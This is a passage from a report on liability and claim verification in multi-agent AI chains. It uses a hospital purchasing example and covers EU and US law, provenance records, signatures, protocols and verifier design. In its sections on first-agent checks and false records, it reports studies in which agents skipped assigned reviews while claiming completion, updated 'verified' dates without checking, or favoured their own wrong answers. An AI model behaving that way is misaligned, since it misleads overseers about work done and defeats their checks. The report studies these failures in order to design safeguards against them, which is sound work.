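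Even so, the patient might find it easier to sue the maker of the device. Another Mondaq article describes a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. The EU's highest court held that if a group of these devices had a significantly higher failure rate than normal, a court could treat any device in the group as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. A failure rate of 2.0% instead of 1.5% might not count as significantly higher.

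### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act instead sets duties that regulators enforce with fines, and it gives the patient no claim for damages. The most relevant duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

Article 25 deals with companies that build on each other's systems. The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market its provider. A deployer or another company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and share information, unless it has clearly ruled out such a change. Article 25 also requires a high-risk system's provider to have a written agreement with its component suppliers that sets out the information,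 technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The deployer must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. These duties would make it easier to find out what happened, but they don't require anyone to compare a figure with its source.

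None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Articles 25 and 26 are in section 3.

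The hospital's system probably wouldn't be high-risk even then, because the Act's list doesn't include buying equipment. If the hospital used the same four agents to rank job applicants, the duties would apply. The classification depends on what the system is used for rather than the number of agents in the chain.

### When the agents come from several companies

In the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* post, Srinivasan argues that AB 316 and the AI Act assume a single AI system with an identifiable developer, deployer and user. When an orchestrator combines agents from several companies, the harm may come from the combination.

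Several legal doctrines are difficult to apply when an orchestrator chooses the components during the task. Under the component parts doctrine, a company that supplies a sound component isn't normally liable when somebody else builds it into a defective product. Srinivasan points out that this doctrine assumes somebody chose the components beforehand. If the orchestrator chose them, a court would have to decide whether the orchestrator's developer assembled a product that it never specified. Agency law raises a similar problem because liability depends on who authorised the act, and the hospital may not know which agents worked for it.

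Srinivasan also thinks AB 316 leaves unclear which of several companies can't blame the AI. But the law seems to bar all of them, because it covers anyone who developed, modified or used the system. It doesn't specify how they should divide the damages.

Srinivasan argues that if nobody recorded what passed between the agents, a plaintiff will find it nearly impossible to prove which agent caused the harm, and the court can't apportion fault. US courts can order a company to hand over its logs, but only if it kept them.

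Missing records matter far less if the patient sues the hospital than if she sues the developers or the hospital tries to recover the compensation from them. She knows which hospital treated her, and she doesn't need to know which agent got the failure rate wrong to argue that the hospital should have checked it.

Courts have sometimes helped people who couldn't know who had hurt them. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. California's Supreme Court let him proceed against the doctors and nurses who had looked after him, and they had to explain what had happened. A court could treat the developers of the hospital's AI systems the same way. But the medical staff had all been caring for the same unconscious patient, and software companies that had never heard of each other would argue that the comparison doesn't fit.

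Weil (2026) and Rossini (2026), both writing in the online law journal *Just Security*, also find the law inadequate. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil proposes three changes to make AI companies accountable for what their systems do. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini sees essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models.

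In the hospital's case, the company that trained the search agent's model may have capped its liability to the agent's developer by contract. The hospital lost only money, so it may have no negligence claim against the company. If the patient sues, the company can argue that it supplied a sound general-purpose component. Each defence may be reasonable, but together they could leave the company paying almost nothing, even if a better model would have read the test report correctly.

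### Who should pay?

The simplest rule would make the deployer pay. If the deployer is a hospital, an injured patient could always find it, and it decides which purchases to entrust to AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that responsibility should lie with those best able to prevent harm, who are often the developers. Supporters of the rule could reply that the hospital can recover its losses from the developers, but that works only if the law limits the liability caps in the developers' contracts.

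Shared liability would let the patient collect everything from one company and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves. Suppose a court awards her $100,000 and puts 50% of the fault on the hospital, 30% on the search agent's developer and 20% on the reviewer agent's developer. If each paid only its own share and the search agent's developer went bankrupt, she would get $70,000. With shared liability, she gets the full $100,000 from the hospital, which has to cover the bankrupt developer's $30,000.

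That can be unfair to a company with a small share of the fault and a lot of money. The split may also be unreliable, because language models often blame the wrong agent. But a court can compare what each company promised, tested and disclosed instead of relying on a model's guess about the decisive step, much as the Kansas judge set different fines for five lawyers who had signed the same briefs.

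Strict liability would make developers pay for harmful errors even if they had been careful, so nobody would have to argue about what counts as reasonable testing. But it could raise prices sharply. Suppose a developer sells a million lookups a year, one in a hundred is wrong, and one in a hundred of those errors causes a $25,000 loss. The developer would owe $2.5 million for 100 losses, which adds $2.50 to the price of every lookup. People looking up train times would help pay for errors in a hospital's lookups. The EU avoids much of this problem by excluding the financial losses of businesses, which can insure themselves or negotiate better terms.

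A legal presumption could deal with missing records. If a developer couldn't show what its agent had received and passed on, the court would assume that the error began with that agent unless the developer proved otherwise. An innocent company might then have to pay because it lost a file, and companies might store more patient data than they should. But a developer can keep a log far more easily than a patient can reconstruct one, and it could limit the log to the figure and its source. The EU's presumption may not go far enough, since it applies when a company withholds evidence it has, not when the company never kept a log.

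Srinivasan suggests another presumption, that the orchestrator's developer bears primary responsibility. The orchestrator chooses the agents and handles every result, so its developer is well placed to keep records and demand guarantees. The presumption could be unfair if the hospital had insisted on a particular search agent, but the developer could rebut it by showing this.

For injuries, shared liability combined with a presumption about missing records seems the best of these options. The patient couldn't have checked anything, and the companies can divide the cost among themselves. The hospital has a weaker case for protection because it chose the system and could have read the test report.

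### Paying for an error and having to check

Rules about who pays for a false claim don't determine who must check it against its source. A manufacturer under strict liability may have to pay even if it did every check it could. Air Canada had to pay for a false answer that its customer had no duty to check. Conversely, if the reviewer agent's developer promised to compare figures with their sources and didn't, it broke its promise even if the manager noticed the mistake in time and nobody lost anything.

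Failing to check a claim can itself be the breach of duty in a negligence case. But a court decides this after the harm, for one set of facts, and most disputes probably settle before a judge explains what the hospital should have done. A contract or regulation can name who must check which figures before anybody relies on them.

Full compensation can lead to less checking. If the search agent's developer had to repay every dollar the hospital lost, the hospital would save nothing by opening the test report, even though that takes only a minute. If the hospital bore the whole loss instead, the developer would have less reason to make its agent more accurate. Courts can reduce compensation when the claimant was also careless, which gives both sides a reason to take care.

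## What information must travel with a claim so that it can be checked?

Making someone responsible for checking the 0.2% figure does little good if they can't find the test report. In the hospital's chain, only the search agent saw the report, and the later agents received the number without its source. A provenance record passed along with the number would let any of them see where it came from.

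### The record for one claim

The record that travels with a claim starts with the claim itself, stated precisely enough to compare with a test result, such as "0.2% of the devices fail" rather than "the device is reliable." It then identifies the source and quotes the relevant passage, so that the reader doesn't have to search a 60-page report for one number. It also states whether the passage supports the claim, who has checked this and how, and what later agents have done with the claim.

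Suppose the search agent quoted the test report correctly but misread the figure when it wrote the claim. The record would look like this by the time the report reaches the manager:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | 0.2% of the devices fail |
| Source | The published test report, with its version and the date the search agent opened it |
| Passage | Page 14: "The failure rate was 2.0%." |
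| Support status | Supported, according to the search agent |
| Checks | None |
| Later changes | The analyst agent computed a $65,000 saving from the figure; the writer agent put both into a report |

The support status needs more than two possible values. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, distinguishes a source that an agent merely cites from one that supports the claim. Evidence can also contradict a claim, an agent can leave out relevant evidence, and new information can invalidate evidence that used to be good. If the testers withdrew their report next year, the hospital could use its records to find every purchase based on it.

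The entry for checks has to describe how each check was done. Failure-First's agents kept updating a "Last verified" date without querying the database, and a record that contains only the word "checked" would allow the same thing. A reader needs to know whether somebody opened page 14 or only compared two of the agents' texts.

A calculated claim needs its own record, with links to the claims it depends on. The $65,000 saving depends on the number of devices, the cost of a failure and both failure rates. A reader who doubts the saving can follow the links to look up each number.

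### Where the record would expose the error

With this record, the analyst agent could catch the error at the first handoff, because the search agent would send it both 0.2% and a passage that gives 2.0%. The later agents and the manager could also notice the mismatch, as long as the record stays attached. A simple program could flag that "0.2%" doesn't appear in the passage, but it would also flag a correct claim if the passage said "two failures per 1,000 devices".

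A reader couldn't find the error from the record if the search agent had also typed 0.2% into the passage, or if it had quoted a real sentence about a different device that does fail 0.2% of the time. The reader would have to open the test report to discover either mistake.

If the figure came from the reseller's web page with the misplaced decimal point, the claim would match the passage. But the record would list a reseller as the source, giving a careful reader a reason to look for the original report.

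Somebody also has to compare the two numbers. Gong and colleagues found that agents sometimes cited the correct passage and still adopted another agent's wrong answer.

### An experiment with records

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether records keep a claim from changing as agents pass it on. They used only claims with too little evidence to support or refute them, drawn from FEVER, a set of statements that people have checked against Wikipedia. Each claim passed through five agents, which received no new evidence.

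The agents ran on five small open-weight models: Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Granite 3.3 8B. In the same-model chains, one model did all five steps. In the mixed chain, each model did one step, always in the order above. Cao and Dou ran every claim three times and averaged the same-model results over the five models.

In one condition, an agent received only the previous agent's text, while in the other it received the claim with its support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return all of these in a structured format. A separate language model then compared each output with the original claim. It counted the two as equivalent if each implied the other, and also checked the output for contradictions and added details that neither the claim nor the evidence supported.

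| Chain | Passed on | Equivalent after stage 1 | Equivalent after stage 5 | Contradicts the original after stage 5 | Unsupported share of details after stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | Text only | 74.7% | 62.7% | 11.4% | 31.1% |
| Same model | Claim and record | 98.1% | 97.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Mixed | Text only | 93.5% | 31.3% | 20.7% | 59.0% |
| Mixed | Claim and record | 100% | 95.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

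With text only, the mixed chain changed far more claims than the same-model chains did. Most of the change came in the last two steps, where the share of claims still equivalent fell from 79.3% after Llama to 41.6% after Mistral and 31.3% after Granite. Because the models always ran in the same order, Cao and Dou can't tell whether Mistral rewrites claims unusually freely or whether any model would have done so at that point.

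The agents didn't always return the record intact. An output passed only if it was in the right format and kept the support status, source, evidence and history that its agent had received.

| Stage | Same-model chains | Mixed chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5% | 100% (Qwen) |
| 2 | 84.3% | 100% (Gemma) |
| 3 | 91.9% | 99.7% (Llama) |
| 4 | 93.6% | 64.6% (Mistral) |
| 5 | 91.5% | 99.9% (Granite) |

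The test compares each agent's output with what that agent received, so an agent that faithfully copied a damaged record would pass. The 99.9% at the end of the mixed chain therefore doesn't mean that nearly all records survived the whole chain. Since 35.4% of outputs failed at Mistral's step, at most 64.6% of the records can have passed at every stage. The same reasoning gives a maximum of 84.3% for the same-model chains. The five failure rates add up to 48.2%, so if no record failed twice, only 51.8% passed at every stage.

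A company could avoid most of these losses by using ordinary software to store the record in a database and give each agent an identifier for the claim, so that no model has to copy the record.

### What the experiment leaves open

A claim can pass through a chain unchanged and still be false. Every claim in the experiment lacked sufficient evidence, and the chains with records delivered almost all of them intact. In the hospital's case, a chain that worked this well would deliver the 0.2% figure to the manager unchanged. The records also reduced the number of outputs that contradicted the original claim, which isn't an improvement when that claim is false.

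The structured format may explain part of the gain. An agent filling in a field for the claim can copy it, but one writing a summary is likely to rephrase it. To separate the effect of the format from the effect of the information about evidence, researchers would need a third condition with the same format but without that information. Cao and Dou say future work should test the parts of the record separately.

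The instructions may also have affected the results. Agents in both conditions had to produce a "concise verified summary", although they had no way to verify anything. Agents that had only the text might have added details to make the claim sound verified, while agents that could see that the evidence was insufficient had less reason to do so.

Cao and Dou also didn't measure whether anyone made better use of the claims. An agent can preserve the words "not enough information" through five steps, and the final reader may still ignore them.

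### Derived from a source or supported by it

Companies need a common format to exchange records. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published the best-known general one, PROV, in 2013. PROV describes things, the activities that used or produced them, and the people, organisations or software responsible. A PROV record could show that the search agent's lookup used the test report and produced the 0.2% figure, and that the analyst agent derived the saving from that figure.

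Wang and colleagues point out that PROV has no standard way to record whether evidence supports or contradicts a claim, so they add relations for both. The search agent derived 0.2% from the test report by misreading it. A PROV record of that derivation would be accurate even though the report contradicts the figure.

Wang and colleagues also separate links by how they were made. Software can record that an agent opened a file. A person or model can judge afterwards whether the file supports the claim. An agent can also simply declare that it does, which they consider the weakest kind because models often cite sources that don't support what they wrote. The search agent's "supported" is such a declaration.

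More detailed logging therefore wouldn't solve the problem. A company could record every word the search agent read and wrote without judging whether page 14 supports the 0.2% figure. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies spend less on finer logs and more on consistent rules for judging support, and on the ability to rerun a step to see whether a piece of evidence changed the outcome.

Existing systems cover only parts of this. *ContextNest* (2026), for example, describes a system that records which documents an AI system drew on, who wrote them and whether anyone has altered them since. Wang and colleagues found no test that covers the whole path from evidence through tools, memory and other agents to the final answer. They found the 71 works they reviewed by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some. Seventeen of the works hadn't been peer-reviewed.

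### Signatures

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key signed a text, and that nobody has changed the text since. If the search agent's developer signed each record, it couldn't later deny having supplied the 0.2%, and the writer agent couldn't alter the record unnoticed. Content Credentials, an industry standard used mainly for images and video, similarly attach signed information about who made a file and how they edited it.

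A signature doesn't show that the signed text is true. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes the same limit in software, where signatures authenticate who published a program and how they built it, but the signed program can still contain hidden malicious code. Signing the 0.2% figure doesn't correct it, and a manager who sees a valid signature might trust the wrong figure more.

A company can also sign the entries in its log and make the log append-only, so that it can add entries but not change old ones. One common method is to include in each entry a short code computed from the previous entry. Changing an old entry would then make the later codes wrong. This protects the hospital from a developer that rewrites its log after a failure, provided that somebody outside the company keeps a copy of a recent code. Otherwise, the developer could recompute all the codes.

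Wang and colleagues found that descriptions of existing tracing systems don't report such protection, so anyone relying on a log has to trust the company that holds it. Separate logs can also be hard to connect. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) notes that two companies may each record their part of a transaction without either having the evidence to verify how the parts are linked. If the search agent's developer logs "sent 0.2%" and the analyst agent's developer logs "received 0.2%", the hospital needs a shared identifier to show that both entries refer to the same message.

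### Replaying the computation

A buyer may also want to know whether a company used the model it promised, since the company could save money by using a cheaper one. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, propose checking this by repeating part of the model's work. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With the same model, prompt, settings, software and hardware, it should produce the same tokens. A checker can supply the prompt and the first part of the answer, let the model continue, and compare the result with the original.

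Chong and colleagues ran Llama 3 on a single graphics card and found that generating a 792-token answer took 32.13 seconds, while checking its last 50 tokens took 2.59 seconds, which is 12.4 times faster. Checking the last 400 tokens was only 1.6 times faster than generating the whole answer.

Several checkers can each test a few randomly chosen segments. If an answer has *k* segments, somebody has tampered with *f* of them, and each of *q* checkers tests *r*, the chance that at least one finds the tampering is

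*P*(detection) = 1 − [C(*k* − *f*, *r*) / C(*k*, *r*)]^*q*

where C(*k*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* segments from *k*. With 20 segments, two of them altered, and five checkers who test three each, the chance is 1 − (816/1,140)⁵, or about 81%. Each checker does little work, but together they regenerate the equivalent of 15 of the 20 segments, so the total saving is small.

A successful replay shows that the stated model and prompt produced the text, but not that the text is true, as Chong and colleagues acknowledge. If the search agent's model misread 2.0% as 0.2%, the replay would reproduce the misreading and confirm that the output was genuine. The method also requires identical hardware and software, so it suits a single company's system better than a chain of agents from four companies that may not share their models.

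The table shows what each method would establish about the hospital's figure.

| Method | What it can establish | What it would leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| PROV record | The search agent got 0.2% from the test report | Whether the test report supports 0.2% |
| Signature | The developer supplied 0.2%, and nobody has changed it since | Whether 0.2% was right when the developer signed it |
| Replay | The stated model and prompt produced 0.2% | Whether the model read the test report correctly |
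| Source passage, compared with the claim | The test report gives 2.0% | Whether the testers measured the rate well |

### What today's protocols carry

Agents from different companies need shared rules for exchanging messages. Two widely used sets are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google developed for communication between agents. Developers can use either to send the evidence for a claim, but neither has a standard field for that evidence.

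In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool can return text, images, links to documents, or structured data such as a table of numbers. *Tools* (2026), part of the current MCP specification, also defines optional labels for the content's intended audience, its importance and when it last changed. It defines no label for the passage that supports a claim or for who has checked the claim.

A developer could design a lookup tool that always returns the failure rate, the document, the page and the passage. The receiving software should then check that each result has this structure. That check would catch a missing page number, but not a misplaced decimal point in the failure rate, because 0.2 and 2.0 are both valid numbers.

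Developers can also add their own data to Model Context Protocol (MCP) messages. In March 2026, contributors warned on the MCP project's blog that standard software won't act on a custom field it doesn't recognise, and that a server (the program that offers a tool) can give a false description of what the tool does. The server's name on a result is also "self-reported and unverified", according to MCP's *mcp types*, a reference for programmers. GitHub and OpenAI have worked on a proposal to label data by trust and sensitivity, which an MCP interest group lists as a draft. The next version of the specification is due on 30 March 2027, according to the project's November 2026 blog post.

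According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the project, A2A 1.0 standardises tasks, messages, task results, and the cards that describe agents. Its developers finalised this version in March 2026. In Google Cloud's technical reference, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, messages and results have room for arbitrary extra information but no field for evidence. The standard signature covers only the agent's card, so it could help the hospital confirm the search agent's description but not the 0.2%.

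An optional A2A extension records which tools and other agents an agent called. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) explains that one agent's log can contain another's, which gives a view of the whole chain. The log could show that the search agent opened a document, but the extension wasn't designed to link a claim to a passage. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) adds that the extension doesn't make logs tamper-evident.

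*Beyond Message Passing* (2026), which compares 18 agent protocols, finds no support for verification in MCP but counts A2A among the few with relatively explicit support for clarification, shared context or verification. An agent can use A2A to ask another agent what it meant, but it can't count on getting evidence. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) gives the example of an orchestrator that receives the summary "Low Risk" and can't use the protocols alone to demand proof of which data the other agent analysed.

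Companies can agree on stricter rules of their own. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) describes a version of A2A for nuclear regulation in which every message has a declared type, a fixed structure and provenance information. The hospital could require something similar from its suppliers, but an agent that an orchestrator picks during a task may not have been given the hospital's rules.

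### Costs and false records

Storage is probably the smallest burden. If a record takes up two kilobytes, a million lookups a year produce two gigabytes. Keeping everything the agents read would take 1.6 terabytes for a million questions, if four agents each read 400 kilobytes per question. Wang and colleagues also count the added complexity of the system and the work of judging whether a source supports a claim, which is harder to automate.

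Privacy is a bigger problem. If the hospital's agents summarised patient files instead of test reports, the quoted passages would contain medical details, and every company in the chain would receive them. The hospital could instead send references to the passages and keep the files, but then only people with access to the files could check the claims. A patient's data is also hard to delete from an append-only log, so the log should contain references rather than passages.

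Developers may also want to protect trade secrets. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) notes that agents can cooperate through A2A without exposing their memory or internal logic. A claim record needn't expose these either, because the hospital can check the 0.2% without knowing the search agent's instructions or how it found the report. Secrecy still conflicts with checking if the source itself is secret, such as a database the developer has paid for. The developer could let an independent auditor inspect it, but the hospital would then have to rely on the auditor's word.

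The most serious risk is that the record sent with a claim is false. A model that can invent a failure rate can also invent the passage and page number cited for it, and report a check that never happened. A dishonest supplier could do the same deliberately. Arslan's experiments with agents' suspicions suggest that a reader given a wrong entry may do worse than one given only the documents.

Developers can make false records less likely by letting the model write as little of them as possible. The software that opens the test report can save the document's address and version and copy the passage directly from the file, so that the model chooses the passage but can't alter its wording. Only the program or person that performed a check should be able to record it. If a developer signs a false record anyway, the hospital at least has evidence of what that developer supplied.

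## Which agent, company or person should be made to check?

A record attached to the 0.2% figure can point to page 14 of the test report, but somebody still has to open the report. The hospital could give that job to the search agent, to every agent that receives the figure, to a separate verifier, to the orchestrator or the last agent in the chain, or to the manager. If an agent gets the job, a company or a person still has to make sure that the agent does it.

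### When is a check worth its cost?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". To find that party in a chain of agents, we need to know what a check costs and how much loss it prevents.

Suppose 2% of a search agent's claims are false, a check catches 75% of the false ones, and each check costs $0.50. A check then prevents an error 0.02 × 0.75 = 1.5% of the time. If an error costs *L*, checking pays when

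0.015 × *L* > $0.50, or *L* > $33

The hospital should check the claim because buying the worse device costs it $25,000 a year, but someone who is only curious about the device doesn't need to.

Now suppose 40 users rely on the same figure. If each of them checks it, they spend $20 in total. The search agent's developer could protect them all by checking it once, for $0.50, before passing it on. This early check is worthwhile if the 40 possible losses add up to more than $33, an average of only 83 cents each, so it can make sense even if no single user would pay for a check.

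But the developer doesn't know what each user will do with the figure. Its users may be 39 people who want background information and one hospital that is about to replace its devices. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested asking who is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. Here the developer knows how often its agent is wrong, while the hospital knows what a mistake would cost.

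One solution is an early check for everybody and a second check by users with a lot at stake. The early check leaves 0.5% of claims false. If the second check catches 75% of those, it prevents an error 0.375% of the time, so it pays when

*L* > $0.50 / (0.005 × 0.75) = $133

For the hospital, the second check is worth 0.00375 × $25,000, or about $94, which is far more than a minute of the manager's time costs. She can use the $133 threshold only if she knows that the first check took place. Otherwise she should assume that 2% of claims are false and check whenever more than $33 is at stake. The second check must also catch errors that the first one missed, which is less likely if both work the same way.

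### Leaving it to the first agent

The search agent can check the claim with the least work because it already has the test report open. But models often overlook their own mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites a study in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking their own work, although they caught the same errors when those came from an outside source.

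Hiding who wrote an answer doesn't stop a model from favoring its own. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images without telling them which model had written each one. The models still accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even after the analysis adjusted for some models being more lenient in general.

Agents may also skip the check without admitting it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed the review was complete or didn't mention the skipped files.

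Defenders of this assignment can reply that a model can check its work differently from how it produced it. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains how a verifier running on the same model can still help by concentrating on one claim, looking up the source again and comparing several attempts at the same task. If the search agent reports 0.2% once and 2.0% twice, the disagreement shows the verifier where to look. The search agent's developer can therefore run the early check, but shouldn't do so by asking the agent whether it is sure.

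### Making every agent check

Every agent can check the figure only if each one receives the test report with it. Having every agent check is also the most expensive option. If the search agent checks once and the analyst, writer and reviewer agents each check again for each of 40 users, they make 121 checks, which cost $60.50.

How much this protects against errors depends on how similar the checks are. Han modelled a series of checks in which an answer is kept only if every check accepts it. Half of the answers are false, correct answers always pass, and each check accepts 30% of the false ones on average. The table shows the probability that an answer that passes every check is correct. In the last column, the checks tend to miss the same errors, with a correlation of 0.3.

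| Number of checks | Independent checks | Correlated checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

Later checks add little because the remaining errors are the ones this kind of check misses. If half the answers are correct at the start and one false answer in twenty passes every check, the probability that a surviving answer is correct can never exceed 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 95%, however many agents check. Han shows that when checks also reject some correct answers, adding more checks can eventually make the surviving answers less reliable. These results come from theory and simulation rather than from real agents.

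Supporters could point to Singh and Pawar's handoff checks, which greatly reduced the errors in the final report, though the first check accounted for most of the reduction. A less demanding version would have each agent confirm only that its input comes with evidence. The analyst agent could refuse to calculate savings from an unsourced failure rate, and it wouldn't have to read the test report.

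### Adding a separate verifier

A separate verifier's only job is to check, but it also needs to be independent of the agents it checks. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) distinguishes four ways a reviewer can be independent: it hasn't seen the conversation that produced the work, it doesn't remember earlier reviews of the work, it isn't subordinate to the work's author, or it runs on a different model.

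A verifier could have all four and still read only the writer agent's report. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that a reviewer's independence comes from the evidence it examines and the task it receives. A separate reviewer that relies on the same misleading document as the author can repeat the author's mistake.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a verifier that fetches each source itself. Every claim must include the location of its evidence, and the verifier rejects any claim whose source it can't retrieve. A program compares exact values, and a model given only the claim and the cited content judges claims that need interpretation. In the hospital's case, the program would compare 0.2% with the 2.0% on page 14.

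The verifier's task should also be narrower than the original task, according to *Apodex 1.1* (2026). A verifier that receives the author's whole history easily adopts the same assumptions, and one that must solve the whole problem again may add its own errors.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 could tell which numbers in AI-written papers were traceable to their evidence. It recognised 95% of the traceable claims but also accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable ones (36%). All 19 gave the wrong source for a number. A strict program certified only about half of the traceable claims. The paper recommends letting the program certify what it can and using the model to sort the rest for human review.

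How reliably a claim can be checked depends heavily on the kind of claim. *Peerify* (2026) tested verifiers on claims from peer reviews of scientific papers. The best verifier was right 86.6% of the time when the reviewed paper contained explicit evidence. No verifier was right more than 38% of the time on a set of 300 hand-labelled claims, where checking often required working out what the reviewer meant. A failure rate printed in a test report is one of the easier claims to check.

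In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), comparing figures with official data or looking up the source text accounted for at least 96% of the false claims a verifier detected. The share found by each method varied with the agent that wrote the memo, so a verifier that could use only one would have missed many errors.

A stricter verifier catches more errors but raises more false alarms. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had verifiers judge answers to maths problems without seeing the solutions. One cheap verifier accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model they tested and 55% of those from a model 28 times larger, because stronger models make subtler mistakes. On harder problems, a stronger verifier accepted only about 5% of the wrong answers. But it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong,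 so it rejected roughly 15% of the correct ones.

Those false alarms matter more when errors are rare. If 2% of the search agent's claims are false, a verifier with the same error rates would reject about two false claims and 14 true ones out of every hundred, and somebody would have to work out which were which. Rajput and colleagues used older models and maths problems, so a verifier that compares numbers with a document should do better.

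### Who checks the verifier?

The hospital can't use a verifier to measure how many errors that same verifier misses. Rajput and colleagues built a system that kept retraining a small model on the answers its verifier had rejected. By the verifier's measure, about 3% of the answers that reached users were wrong, but the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%.

A second verifier helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that two checkers both accept a false claim as

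*P*(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each one accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. They tested 15 open-weight models in pairs, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the verdicts it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

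Putting those correlations into the formula shows why. Suppose the first verifier misses 25% of errors.

| Second verifier | Correlation | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 25%, fully independent | 0 | 6.3% |
| Misses 25%, different family | 0.26 | 11.1% |
| Misses 25%, same family | 0.36 | 13.0% |
| Misses 10%, same family | 0.36 | 7.2% |

A more accurate verifier from the same family does better here than an equally accurate one from a different family. The correlation also affects when the manager should check again. With a correlation of 0.36, a second check that misses 25% of all errors catches only 48% of those the first one missed. This raises her threshold from $133 to $208, still far below what the hospital has at stake.

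Adding more verifiers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence related to another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent models with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements with the majority, because Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed.

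Larger panels can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimated that its 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel did better than any single judge. Using models from different families also limits favouritism. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues found that models favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

Most of these models judged from the text they were given. Han recommends varying the source of evidence, the kind of check or the model family. For the hospital, a program that compares the figure with page 14 would add more than a tenth model that assesses whether 0.2% sounds plausible.

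### Giving it to the orchestrator or the last agent

The orchestrator has the original question and the results from every agent. It may also have information that the search agent lacks, such as the hospital's plan to buy something. But checking the claim at the end for each of 40 users costs $20, while checking it once earlier in the chain costs $0.50. The end checks cost even more if somebody first has to work back from a $65,000 saving to a failure rate.

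A mistake by the orchestrator can also affect every agent that depends on it. If the last agent must check instead, it may, like the hospital's reviewer agent, have neither the test report nor the power to stop the purchase.

Defenders can reply that the orchestrator can send the figure to a verifier instead of checking it itself, and hold back the report until the verifier responds. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, teams generally did better when one agent was responsible for the whole result and could change any part of it. An orchestrator needs similar authority, and software should enforce it, because an agent can overlook a rule in a prompt.

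### Delegating only what can be verified

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), proposes a way to combine these roles in a chain. It starts from "contract-first decomposition", the rule that an agent should delegate a task only if there is a precise way to verify the result. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent should divide the task further until the available checks can handle each part.

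The answer to the hospital's question, "Would this device save money?", is hard to verify as a whole. An orchestrator could divide the question into finding the failure rates, finding the cost of a failure, and calculating the savings. It could then check the rates and the cost against documents and repeat the calculation.

The parties agree on the form of verification before the work starts. Tomašev and colleagues describe four forms. The agent that delegated the task can inspect the result, or a trusted third party can. A cryptographic proof can show that a program ran correctly without revealing private data. Or several agents can submit answers, and those that give the majority answer share a reward.

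Payment depends on verification too. The agent doing the work puts down a deposit, and the result stands unless the delegating agent challenges it within a set period. If they can't settle the dispute automatically, a panel of experts or AI agents decides who gets the money.

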